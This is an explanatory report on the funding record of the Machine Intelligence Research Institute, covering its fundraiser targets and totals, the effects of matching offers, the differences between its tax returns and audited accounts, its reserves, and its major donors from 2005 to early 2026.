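# MIRI's funding record: fundraising targets, amounts raised, major donors and reserves

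## What MIRI is and where its financial figures come from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than humans. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name at the end of January 2013. Below, "MIRI" means the organisation under either name.

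MIRI (2025) gives its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. This slightly simplifies the early years, when staff also ran the Summit and a programme of rationality training, which they passed to the Center for Applied Rationality. *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. MIRI made a larger change in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time. MIRI would therefore press governments for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and put its case to a broad public, while continuing some research. In its 2024 newsletter MIRI called public communication and policy change its new top priority, and in 2025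 its board chair, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI's spending reflects this change. It spent $5.1 million on research and $0.9 million on outreach in 2023, according to its *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024). In 2025 it spent $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach, according to its *Financial Statements* for that year. MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so spending on technical research has probably fallen by more than these figures suggest. When MIRI appealed to donors again at the end of 2025, it wrote that it did not know how many of its past funders would pay for the new work.

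MIRI depends on donations because it has very little to sell. Between 2010 and 2024 it reported revenue of $65.5 million to the tax authority, of which $61.6 million, or 94%, was gifts and grants. (The totals are sums of the yearly figures in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of MIRI's tax data compiled by the news organisation ProPublica.) Income from programmes, chiefly the Summit, made up between 17% and 30% of revenue in 2010 to 2012, and almost disappeared once MIRI no longer ran the conference. The book brought in most or all of the $377,593 that MIRI recorded as book sales and royalties in 2025, but MIRI expected no net income from it because producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned.

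Investment income is a partial exception. MIRI's 2024 tax return lists $619,340 in interest and dividends, slightly more than the year's $595,907 in gifts and grants. But MIRI earned that income on earlier donations it had not yet spent, so the money still came indirectly from donors.

### The sources and their limits

Four kinds of document carry figures on MIRI's funding, and they measure different things.

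Fundraiser posts are MIRI's own appeals, with a target, usually a matching offer (a funder's promise to add a dollar for each dollar that others give, up to a cap), a final total and sometimes a count of donors. They are the only source for how much MIRI hoped to raise and why. But they can be a very poor guide to a year's income. In late 2025 MIRI set a target of $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants funded largely by Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype. MIRI later reported that supporters had helped it raise just over $1.8 million and secure the whole match. Donors had to give at least $1.6 million to unlock the match, so the $1.8 million cannot include it, and the campaign raised about $3.4 million in total. Yet MIRI recorded $1,471,502 in contributions and $818,454 in grants and contracts in its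 audited accounts for all of 2025, a total of $2.29 million. At least $1.1 million of the campaign must therefore fall outside the 2025 accounts. This is most likely the match, or a large part of it, recorded in 2026.

The main source for individual donors is MIRI's *Top Contributors* web page, which MIRI last updated on 30 April 2026. By then, 4,813 people and organisations had given to MIRI. The page lists only those who gave $5,000 or more and wish to be recognised, and it gives lifetime totals, which do not show when anyone gave. The totals include "matching funds leveraged", which is money that someone else paid because the donor gave. If MIRI also credits that money to the funder who paid it, adding up the totals would count some dollars twice.

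Funders publish their own pages for single grants, which give dates and purposes. One example is Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In February 2019 it recommended general support for MIRI over two years, on top of a three-year grant from October 2017. In November 2019 it added money and updated the figure on the page, which is now $2,652,500. That total is therefore more than the February 2019 award, and it may be even further from MIRI's income for 2019. Pages like this record the award but not when each instalment arrived.

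Yearly totals have to come from Form 990, the public return that US tax-exempt organisations file each year, and from MIRI's financial statements, which outside accountants examine. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, accountants reviewed the statements for 2012 to 2015 and audited those for 2016 to 2025. In a review, the accountant asks questions and looks for figures that do not fit, but does not test the underlying evidence as an auditor does. These documents are by far the best evidence of how much MIRI received, spent and had left, but they are nearly useless for identifying donors. Form 990 lists large contributors in Schedule B, but the public copy normally hides their identities. In the 2018 return as reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page on a website that republishes nonprofit filings, the word "RESTRICTED" fills every field for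 a contributor's name, address and amount.

### Contributions, revenue, net assets and reserves

Contributions are the gifts and grants that MIRI received in a year, as reported on its Form 990. Revenue also includes investment income, sales and fees, but losses are subtracted, so it can be lower than contributions. In 2021 MIRI had contributions of $25,771,321 and revenue of $25,558,423, because it lost $495,133 on the sale of assets, which exceeded its other income. A fundraiser total is the amount MIRI says it raised in one campaign with specific dates, and it may include matching money or pledges that MIRI has yet to receive.

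Net assets are what MIRI owns minus what it owes at the end of the year. MIRI uses "reserves" to mean the money it has on hand for future spending. The two are close, but net assets can include things that can't be used to pay salaries. At the end of 2025 MIRI had net assets of $12,369,862, including office equipment, leasehold improvements and a security deposit. The financial assets it could spend within a year were $11,953,059.

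Donors' conditions can make a larger difference. Accountants divide net assets into those with and those without donor restrictions, and a restriction may concern only time, with the donor giving now for use later. At the end of 2024, MIRI had $6,085,297 in time-restricted net assets, about two fifths of its total net assets. It would be odd to exclude this money from MIRI's reserves, since MIRI already had it and the restriction was due to lapse, but MIRI could not yet spend it.

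Time restrictions also affect how MIRI's yearly income should be read. MIRI counts a restricted gift as revenue when it records the gift. When the restriction ends, MIRI moves the money from the restricted column to the unrestricted one, and total revenue does not change. In 2024 MIRI released $3,066,425 from restrictions, against total revenue of $2,065,433, according to its *Financial Statements* (2025). So in a year with low contributions, MIRI may be spending, as planned, a gift it recorded some years earlier.

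### Two revenue figures for 2018

MIRI reported 2018 revenue of $5,708,399 on Form 990 and $4,919,510 in its audited accounts. Both figures are correct, although the second is $788,889 lower.

The gap between the two revenue figures comes from unrealised losses on investments, which are falls in the price of assets the owner has not sold. US accounting rules required MIRI to include these losses in its audited revenue, whereas the tax return counts gains and losses as revenue only when the owner sells. Form 990 includes a schedule on which an organisation reconciles its return with its audited accounts. MIRI's schedule, which Siviq reproduces, lists only net unrealised losses of $788,889. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI three years' support in October 2017, and booking such a grant at once in one document and year by year in the other could have caused a similar gap, but the schedule lists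 no such difference. Expenses were $3,660,550 in both documents.

The two calculations meet again at net assets. MIRI started 2018 with $7,646,931. On the tax return, revenue less expenses gives a surplus of $2,047,849, from which MIRI then subtracts the unrealised loss on a separate line:

$7,646,931 + $2,047,849 − $788,889 = $8,905,891

In the audited version the loss is already inside revenue, so the surplus is only $1,258,960:

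$7,646,931 + $1,258,960 = $8,905,891

Later years follow the same pattern, with some smaller items added. The table sets the tax figures from ProPublica beside the audited ones.

| Year | Revenue on Form 990 | Revenue in the audited accounts | Unrealised gain or loss | Other items in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $4,919,510 | −$788,889 | none |
| 2022 | $1,906,891 | −$490,936 | −$2,430,345 | +$32,530, donated office space |
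| 2023 | $1,863,044 | $2,998,202 | +$910,574 | +$224,584, donated office space |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $2,065,433 | +$558,102 | −$27,580, investment fees |

These items account for the whole gap in every year, to within $12. The auditors count the value of the free office space as both income and an expense, while the tax return leaves it out. The auditors also deduct the fees from investment income, while the tax return lists them under expenses.

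Of the four years, 2022 has the most striking difference, with revenue of $1.9 million on the tax return and below zero in the audit. There is also a third figure for 2023, $2,974,646, which MIRI printed a year later as a comparison, apparently after it had begun to subtract investment fees from revenue.

None of this affects the donation figures. For 2022, 2023 and 2024, the contributions on Form 990 match the contributions and grants in the audited accounts to within a dollar, and net assets match exactly. Total expenses differ between the two documents in those years, mainly because of the office space and the fees, but never by more than about $220,000. Revenue differs by far more, and it is a poor measure of donors' support because it moves with the stock market.

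### Gaps in the record

ProPublica has extracted figures only from 2010 onwards. For 2001 to 2009 it provides the returns as documents, and an older version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists returns back to 2000. Figures from these earlier returns have to be extracted by hand. A reader with no ties to MIRI did this for 2002 to 2009 and published the results on the forum LessWrong as *SIAI* (2011).

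The early returns are uneven. MIRI filed Form 990-EZ, a shorter version for small organisations, in four of the eight years. The opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 lower than the previous year's figures implied, probably because MIRI had left some programme expenses out of one part of the 2005 return. In 2009 MIRI reported a theft of $118,803. Its list of accountants' reviews starts with 2012, so there are apparently none to check the early returns against. The sums are small by later standards. MIRI closed 2004 with about $32,000, and its net assets were still under $440,000 at the end of 2010, so an error in the early filings can distort the picture of those years but hardly that of the whole record. Unlike the modern returns, the 2009 filing gave details of large donations for several earlier years, which the 2011 reader could use to identify who gave much of the money.

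A more serious gap is that the Top Contributors page omits three of MIRI's largest donors, who are anonymous. They appear on a separate list of contributors who have given at least $500,000, where three of the twelve entries are unnamed investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. One gave in 2018 and 2021, another in 2017 and the third in 2026. The donor from 2018 and 2021 is listed first, ahead of Open Philanthropy. MIRI does not state that it ranks the list by size, but the named donors appear in descending order of their lifetime totals, so the Top Contributors page very probably omits MIRI's biggest donor.

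The shorter list, of largest donors, is also incomplete. It omits SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund (an effective altruism grantmaking fund) and MIRI board member Blake Borgeson, although each has a lifetime total above $500,000 on MIRI's Top Contributors page. MIRI may have included SFF's grants in Tallinn's entry, but that would not explain the other two omissions.

The gifts of early 2026 are the hardest to check, because MIRI's audited accounts cover only the years up to the end of 2025. MIRI expects to publish its audited 2026 accounts in late 2027. Until then, the evidence for these gifts is what MIRI and its donors choose to make public.

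## Fundraising targets, amounts raised and matching offers

In the winter of 2005–06, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel backed MIRI's first matching challenge by promising to match donations up to $100,000. Donors gave enough to use the full amount, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Most of MIRI's fundraisers until 2014 also offered matching. MIRI dropped matching in the summer of 2015, later resumed it with money from other backers, and ran no formal fundraiser from 2020 to 2024.

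The totals in the table include matching money, and a dash means no figure or name is known. The table leaves out any drives from 2008 to late 2010 and in the winter of 2014.

| Dates | Target or matching cap | Total | Donors | Who matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Dec 2005 – 19 Feb 2006 | $100,000 cap | $200,000 | – | Peter Thiel |
| From May 2007 | $400,000 challenge | apparently missed | – | Peter Thiel |
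| 21 Dec 2010 – 20 Jan 2011 | $125,000 cap | $250,000 | – | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans |
| Summer 2011, met 29 Aug | $125,000 cap | $250,000 | – | about 20 regular donors |
| Winter 2011–12, to 20 Jan | $100,000 goal | – | – | – |
| July 2012, met 29 July | $150,000 cap | $300,000 | – | "several major donors" |
| 6 Dec 2012 – 20 Jan 2013 | $115,000 goal | $230,000 | – | – |
| Summer 2013, deadline 15 Aug | $200,000 cap | $400,000 | – | Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall, Alexei Andreev |
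| Winter 2013, met by 26 Dec | $250,000 cap | about $333,000 to $400,000 | – | Peter Thiel |
| Summer 2014, deadline 15 Aug | $200,000 cap | $400,000 | 116 | Tallinn, Evans, Schwall |
| July – Aug 2015 | five steps, $250,000 to $6M | $631,957 | 263 | no matching offer |
| Winter 2015 | – | about $328,000 | – | – |
| 16 Sept – 31 Oct 2016 | $750,000, $1M, $1.25M | $589,248 | 251 | employers |
| Dec 2017 | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25M | $2,504,625 | 358 | Dan Smith, Tom and Martin Crowley; employers |
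| 26 Nov – 31 Dec 2018 | $500,000, $1.2M | $951,817 | 348 | Double Up Drive, Facebook, WeTrust, employers |
| 2 – 31 Dec 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | 259 | Facebook, employers |
| Dec 2025 | $6M (stretch target $10M) | $3,402,437 | about 350 | SFF |

Nearly all the early totals are exactly twice the matching cap, because MIRI counted donations only up to the cap and then doubled that amount. It announced totals of $250,000 in *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* and again in *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011), $300,000 in its *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) and $230,000 in *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013). These figures exclude any gifts beyond the cap.

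In winter 2013, by contrast, Thiel offered to match gifts from "new large donors" three to one and all other gifts one to one, up to $250,000. MIRI reached that cap but did not say how much donors other than Thiel had given. *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) reported ten new large donors. If each gave at least $5,000, the sum MIRI had asked of them, their gifts used at least $150,000 of Thiel's match, and the remaining donors needed to give at most $100,000 to use the rest. Donors other than Thiel therefore probably gave between $83,000 and $150,000 to reach the cap.

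The results of two early fundraisers are doubtful or unknown. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced Thiel's $400,000 challenge, but donors discussing it a few years later remembered it as a failure. One thought MIRI had raised less than half by the deadline, and another thought it had raised about $270,000. *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 by 20 January. Louie's *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) gives the progress in its title, but the final sum is unknown. The summer 2013 drive may have run late. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013) gave a deadline of 15 August, but the completion notice on the LessWrong version, *MIRI’s 2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013), is dated 15 September.

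### How MIRI set its targets

Up to 2014, MIRI's fundraising target was usually the amount that donors had promised to match. The targets are therefore a poor guide to what MIRI needed, and its long run of successful fundraisers in those years was partly due to the modest size of the matching offers.

Nate Soares, who had just become executive director, changed this in the summer of 2015 by setting five targets and describing what MIRI would do at each (Soares 2015). With $250,000 it could hire one to three more researchers and still have twelve months' runway (reserves divided by expected yearly spending). With $500,000 it could build a team of ten. $1.5 million and $3 million would pay for wider recruiting and stronger operations, and $6 million would start a second research team working on a different approach. Donors gave $631,957, which passed the first two targets and was about a tenth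 of the top one. It was MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then.

Later targets followed MIRI's budget more closely. In 2016 MIRI set three targets, the lowest of which was $750,000. Donors fell about $160,000 short of it, but gifts in November and December made up the difference. MIRI (2017) based its next targets on a runway of a year and a half, assuming the campaign would bring in about a third of all donations up to the start of 2019. The campaign raised twice its highest target.

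The 2018 calculation was simpler because MIRI just wanted to raise enough in one year to pay for the next. By late November it had raised about $4.3 million, and it expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, so it set a first target of $500,000. It set a second target of $1.2 million to cover its highest estimate of 2019 spending, $5.5 million. MIRI (2018) also considered a target of $100,000, which would have covered the lowest estimate, but thought so low a figure would mislead donors.

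Whether a campaign succeeded depends a good deal on how MIRI set its target. MIRI called its 2018 campaign a success after raising $951,817, but that sum would have missed the single $1 million goal that MIRI (2019) set a year later. MIRI based its $6 million target for 2025 on the gap between its reserves and two years' spending.

The number of donors has varied much less than the amount raised. From 2015 on, every campaign with a known count had between about 250 and 360 donors, while totals ranged from under $600,000 to $3.4 million. MIRI's fundraiser page gives 358 donors for 2017, but its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) gives 341. In 2019 and 2025, MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one, so the true numbers were higher.

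A few large gifts explain most of the variation. MIRI's *Fundraising Success* (2018) lists $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, $367,575 from the bitcoin investor Christian Calderon, and a $300,000 match from three poker players. Together they made up 57% of the 2017 total.

### Fundraiser totals and yearly income

In 2015 a fundraiser total was still a fair guide to MIRI's income. The year's two campaigns brought in $960,000 of roughly $1.6 million in revenue, or 60%. (Subtracting the summer total from that $960,000 gives the winter figure in the table.)

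The fundraiser's share of MIRI's annual contributions then fell quickly. The December 2017 campaign brought in about 44% of that year's money. MIRI had already raised about $3.16 million that year, including a $1.01 million gift of Ethereum and the first $1.25 million of Open Philanthropy's three-year grant. The same rough method gives a share of 18% for 2018. In 2019 the fundraiser brought in $601,120, or 13% of the roughly $4.55 million in contributions on MIRI's tax return.

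Poor fundraising in December therefore hurt MIRI less in 2019 than it would have four years earlier. MIRI missed its goal by $400,000 but said it could still pursue most of its growth plans.

### The weak result of 2019

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall, without ranking them. Cryptocurrency was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors told MIRI they were waiting for better prices. Others disliked MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private, or felt it kept them from judging the work. A change in US tax law had led some supporters to change the size and timing of their gifts. Some who had been "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) had left to work on the problem directly.

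MIRI also wondered whether donors thought an organisation that had grown so much would do less with each extra dollar, and whether its advice to give early had led people to donate in 2017 and 2018 rather than later. It had only one counterfactual matching opportunity in 2019, compared with three in 2018. (A match is counterfactual if the charity receives the money only because other donors gave.) The last reason was chance, since one to four large donors strongly affect the total each year, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

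MIRI's own figures allow a rough test of two of these. Cryptocurrency donations fell from about $1.65 million in 2017 (66% of the total) to $57,000 in 2018 (about 6%), a larger drop than the fall in the total. The total fell by a further $351,000 in 2019, and lost cryptocurrency donations could explain at most $57,000 of that.

Matching explains the decline better. About 37% of the 2018 total, or $352,000, was matching money, according to MIRI. The 2019 total also includes matching, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which lists $45,915 from Facebook but gives no figure for employers' matching. If employers' matching was close to the previous year's $62,000, matching money fell by some $244,000, about 70% of the decline. MIRI suggested that fewer matches may have put off donors who like leverage, but most of the effect probably came from the loss of the matching money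 itself.

### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI did not run another fundraiser until December 2025. It aimed to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million coming from donors and the rest from SFF's match. At one point in December the public counter showed $547,024, half of it matching money, and one reader, extrapolating from the pace so far, expected donors to give $368,000 in total.

Donors gave $1,802,437, or 41% of the $4.4 million they were supposed to give. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) divides this into $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on 31 December. SFF's match brought the total to $3,402,437, or 56.7% of the target. (MIRI also gives the total as $3,409,437, which is $7,000 more than the sum of the parts and probably a mistake.)

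Of the roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38% of the money. The 155 returning donors gave about twice as much each on average. Many people were willing to pay for MIRI's new work, which partly resolves the doubt it had expressed about who would.

MIRI described its 2025 campaign as its largest ever. This is true if matching money is included, since the campaign then raised about $898,000 more than the 2017 one. The 2017 total also included matching money, as MIRI said during that campaign, with $300,000 coming from the poker players. Without matching money, donors gave about $2.2 million in 2017 and $1.8 million in 2025, so MIRI's claim holds only if SFF's match counts. However, Buterin's single gift made up more than a third of the $2.2 million, and without it the 2017 figure drops to $1.44 million, below the 2025 figure.

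MIRI had missed its target, so it expected to spend a lot of time on fundraising in 2026, but it received large gifts early in the year. Its recent updates include no appeal for the end of 2026, and it seems not to have begun one by early December.

### Did the matching offers add money?

In its matching years MIRI told donors that they could "double your impact". If the matcher would otherwise have given MIRI nothing, that is correct: a gift of $100 brings MIRI $200. If the matcher would have given the full amount anyway, the same gift brings $100. More generally, if the matcher would have given a fraction *p* of the matching money regardless, a gift of $1 that draws a further $1 from the match adds

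$1 + (1 − *p*)

dollars. A gift adds only $1 if other donors would have used up the match without it.

Readers of LessWrong raised this problem in 2011, when about 20 of MIRI's regular donors had put up the $125,000 match. One reader asked whether these donors had agreed to spend any unmatched money on something else, such as a party, and if not, why they wouldn't just give it to MIRI once the matching period ended. One of the matchers replied that if donors met 80% of the challenge, he or she would give 80% of a planned $1,100 and spend the rest on a party that would not otherwise have happened. But the matcher called this plan "totally non-binding", so MIRI could still have received the full $1,100 even if donors fell short.

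Another reader answered with a small model. It assumes that a matcher values money reaching MIRI by its cube root, so that each further dollar matters less, and values money kept at face value. If every dollar the matcher gives brings in one from somebody else, the best size of gift rises by about 41%, so someone who would have given $100 now offers $141. Because $100 of that would have been given anyway, *p* is about 0.71, and a matched dollar is worth $1.29 to MIRI, not $2. The result depends on the cube root, which the reader simply picked. With a logarithm instead, the best gift does not change and the match adds nothing.

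Other replies apply even if the matcher would have given the full amount anyway. A deadline and a progress bar may prompt other people to give. Small gifts also raise the share of MIRI's support that counts as public under US tax rules, which lets it accept more from large donors. A matcher may also use the response to judge how much support MIRI has, as one reader guessed Thiel had done in 2007. The best evidence that a match led other donors to give is from winter 2013, when MIRI credited the three-to-one offer with bringing in an "uncommonly high number" of new large donors.

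It is harder to establish whether the matchers would have given the money anyway. In *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, MIRI promised that Tallinn and Evans would match every contribution until 20 January 2011, up to the cap. Both men were already donors, and MIRI did not say what would happen to any unused matching funds.

In 2015, MIRI ran a fundraiser without a match because, Soares explained, "large donors who would normally contribute matching funds are donating to the fundraiser proper." At least some of the usual matchers were therefore willing to give unconditionally. The lack of a match didn't visibly put off other donors either, since the number of donors rose from 116 in the summer of 2014 to 263. This isn't a clean test, because public interest in AI risk grew sharply in 2015 and the old matchers may have given less than they would have promised as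 a match. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with a value of *p* near zero.

Matches funded by outsiders are stronger evidence that matching brought MIRI extra money. *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) reported more than $60,000 in matching and prizes from Silicon Valley Gives, a regional giving event, and said that the sources would not otherwise have given to MIRI. Facebook's $7 million pool in 2018 lasted about 16 seconds, in which 11 MIRI donors had $40,072 matched. In the same campaign, WeTrust ran a match in Ethereum for 18 nonprofits and divided the pool largely by the number of separate donors each one attracted. MIRI had 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the next charity, and received over 91% of the matching money. All this was almost certainly extra money for MIRI. But the pools were limited, so much of it would otherwise have gone to other charities, and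 a donor who also values those charities' work should count the gain as less than the full amount.

Like the 2010–11 offer, SFF's 2025 offer came from a funder that already knew MIRI well, but it had a stated condition that MIRI would receive the $1.6 million only to the extent that donors matched it. Someone who worked part-time for SFF confirmed during the campaign that any unmatched money would go back to Tallinn, and guessed that SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less" if MIRI had not asked for a match. If that guess is right, the arrangement added only a modest amount to what SFF would have given anyway. Once SFF had set the terms, though, the amount it gave did depend on donors' gifts.

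How much matching money a gift drew from SFF depended on when it was given. On Christmas Eve, donors were still more than $1 million short of the full match, so someone giving then could reasonably expect SFF to match each dollar. By the end of the month, this was much less certain. MIRI's first count, in January, came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough for the full match. After MIRI added late cheques, pledges and employers' matching, the total exceeded the threshold by $202,437, which SFF did not match.

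## The major donors and how far MIRI depended on them

Peter Thiel was MIRI's most important donor in its early years. In February 2011 MIRI staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that by rough estimate MIRI had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. That would put his share between 36% and 50%. MIRI's 2010 tax return lists contributions of $756,002, so if "the past year" meant roughly 2010, Thiel's share was closer to a third.

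The Thiel Foundation has given MIRI a total of $1,627,000, nearly all of it before 2015. In November 2021, MIRI still classed the foundation as a past contributor, meaning that it had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. MIRI never received more than $1.33 million in contributions in any year from 2010 to 2014, so the foundation's money was a much larger share of its funding than the same sum would be today.

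The other prominent backer MIRI named to Karnofsky was Jaan Tallinn. According to MIRI's staff, Tallinn became a donor after he spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal of MIRI's ideas and found nobody.

MIRI credits Tallinn with $1,631,447, which is $4,447 more than the Thiel Foundation, and credits SFF separately with $3,372,000. Most of SFF's money was probably also Tallinn's. Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, lists him as the source of one SFF grant to MIRI in 2020 and another in 2021. He also funded the $1.6 million match of 2025, which very likely makes up almost half of SFF's total. But Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* lists Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer, as the source of an $82,000 SFF grant in 2021. That grant was for AI Impacts, a research project whose money MIRI held.

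The two entries together put Tallinn's total at about $5 million, though this may count some money twice. SFF had already recommended grants to MIRI by the time of MIRI's 2021 list, but the list had no entry for SFF, so MIRI may have credited some of those grants to Tallinn. Some or all of the $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on existential risk, may also have originally come from Tallinn, which would raise his total to up to about $6.1 million.

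### Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky told MIRI in 2011 that he agreed with many of its controversial views, including that AI could threaten human survival, but was "a pretty long way from sold" on its team and approach. He wanted to see impressive achievements, or endorsements from people well placed to judge the work. MIRI had no immediate plans for more money. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest institutional funder.

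Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with a $500,000 grant that made up about 22% of MIRI's contributions that year. It had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research. After its advisers reviewed several papers, it concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda was less promising than other work Open Philanthropy could fund. It still made the grant, partly because it thought this judgment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and it was hard to find people clearly qualified to judge the results.

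In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which raised its yearly support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. It was still sceptical of the research overall, but saw a better case that the work might be extremely valuable. A machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. This was close to the kind of outside endorsement Karnofsky had asked for in 2011. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants to other AI safety groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

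Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $2,112,500 in early 2019, which it later raised to $2,652,500, and $7,703,750 in 2020. Of the 2020 award, $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, rather than from Moskovitz and Tuna. The 2020 award was larger than the total contributions MIRI recorded that year ($7,629,217), so MIRI must have recorded part of it later.

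These four awards add up to $14,606,250, but MIRI's list gives Open Philanthropy's total as $15,925,143. The 2021 version of the list gave $14,758,050, which is $151,800 more than the four awards. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 in 2018 for a programme to retrain people for work on AI safety, which leaves $1,800 of that difference unexplained. MIRI increased the listed total by $1,167,093 between November 2021 and April 2026. Some of this increase was probably for AI Impacts. MIRI kept that project's money in a separate restricted fund, which held $416,870 at the end of 2023 according to MIRI's accounts, but the accounts do not name the donors.

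Open Philanthropy's four awards equal about 47% of MIRI's contributions from 2016 to 2021 if two very large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 are excluded, and 28% if they are included. The lower figure is a poor measure of MIRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy for most of the period, because the gifts arrived only in the last year.

### Cryptocurrency donors

MIRI received large gifts of cryptocurrency well before 2021. In 2014, McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems, gave it XRP, Ripple's currency. His lifetime donations to MIRI total $773,137. MIRI lost $129,329 on asset sales that year, perhaps because XRP fell in price before MIRI sold it.

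In 2017 Buterin gave $763,970, or 13% of MIRI's contributions, and an anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, which was another 17%. Together with Open Philanthropy's first instalment of $1.25 million, these gifts made up just over half of the year's contributions.

MIRI received far larger gifts in May 2021. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous long-time supporter gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a currency meant to hold a steady value. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. The day before the announcement, Vitalik Buterin made what MIRI called a surprise donation of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159.

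The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 starting in 2025. MIRI likened this to a multi-year grant. The gift could therefore cover between 36% and 47% of the expenses MIRI reported on its tax returns in each of the first four years. MIRI mentioned no such limit on Buterin's gift.

The two gifts came to about 77% of MIRI's 2021 contributions of $25,771,321, going by the $19,970,988 that MIRI announced. The accounts imply a slightly higher share. MIRI's time-restricted balance fell by $2.5 million in 2024, to $6,085,297. Adding back $2.5 million for each year from 2021 to 2024 gives the value at which MIRI must have recorded the MKR:

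$6,085,297 + 4 × $2,500,000 = $16,085,297

This is $492,468 more than MIRI got for the tokens, and nearly equals the $495,133 that it lost on asset sales in 2021. The price of MKR evidently fell a little between the gift and the sale. At the recorded value, the two gifts made up 79% of the year's contributions.

MIRI gave no reason for either gift. Buterin made several other donations at about the same time, most of them much larger. A commenter on *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, listed $1 billion for Covid relief in India and $330 million for the Methuselah Foundation, which works on ageing. Those two gifts were mostly in newer cryptocurrencies whose prices dropped sharply once the news spread, so they were worth less than those amounts. Even so, his gift to MIRI, the third largest it had ever received, was a minor part of his giving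 that month.

MIRI has noted that donors with cryptocurrency wealth tend to give more in boom years, and it suggested that weak cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced donations to its December fundraiser.

### The gifts of early 2026

In January 2026, when MIRI was about $2.8 million short of its $6 million fundraising goal, an anonymous donor offered it $2.9 million, evidently to close the gap. The donor's reasons for supporting MIRI were unclear. The donor is almost certainly the anonymous Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists for 2026.

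Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI credited him personally and did not mention Open Philanthropy. Its announcement does not include his reasons or any conditions on the gift. There is no direct evidence so far that the gift signalled approval of MIRI's turn towards public communication and policy, though that is a natural reading.

Together, the two gifts were more than twice the total of about $5.7 million in gifts and grants that MIRI had recorded in the previous four years.

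### Named donors and the people behind them

MIRI's Top Contributors page omits the largest anonymous donors, and its order is misleading because it lists organisations separately from the people who fund them. The page also has no entry for Moskovitz, and the $10 million can't be in Open Philanthropy's total, which has risen by only $1.2 million since 2021. The table regroups the largest sums by who most likely provided the money.

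| Source of the money | Approximate total | How the total is made up |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $24.5M | Open Philanthropy's total without Delo's $1.46M, plus Moskovitz's $10M |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | $16.6M | the MKR at its sale price, plus $1.01M in ether |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4M | his own gifts |
| Jaan Tallinn | $5.0M | his own gifts and SFF's |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor (2026) | $2.9M | one gift |
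| Peter Thiel | $1.6M | the Thiel Foundation's gifts |
| Ben Delo | $1.5M | his share of Open Philanthropy's 2020 award |

The largest figure is a little too high if other people's money went into Open Philanthropy's grants. Tallinn's figure could be slightly too high because of McCaleb's $82,000 and possible double counting. Or it could be more than $1 million too low, depending on how much of BERI's money is counted as his. Counting all of it would move him ahead of Buterin.

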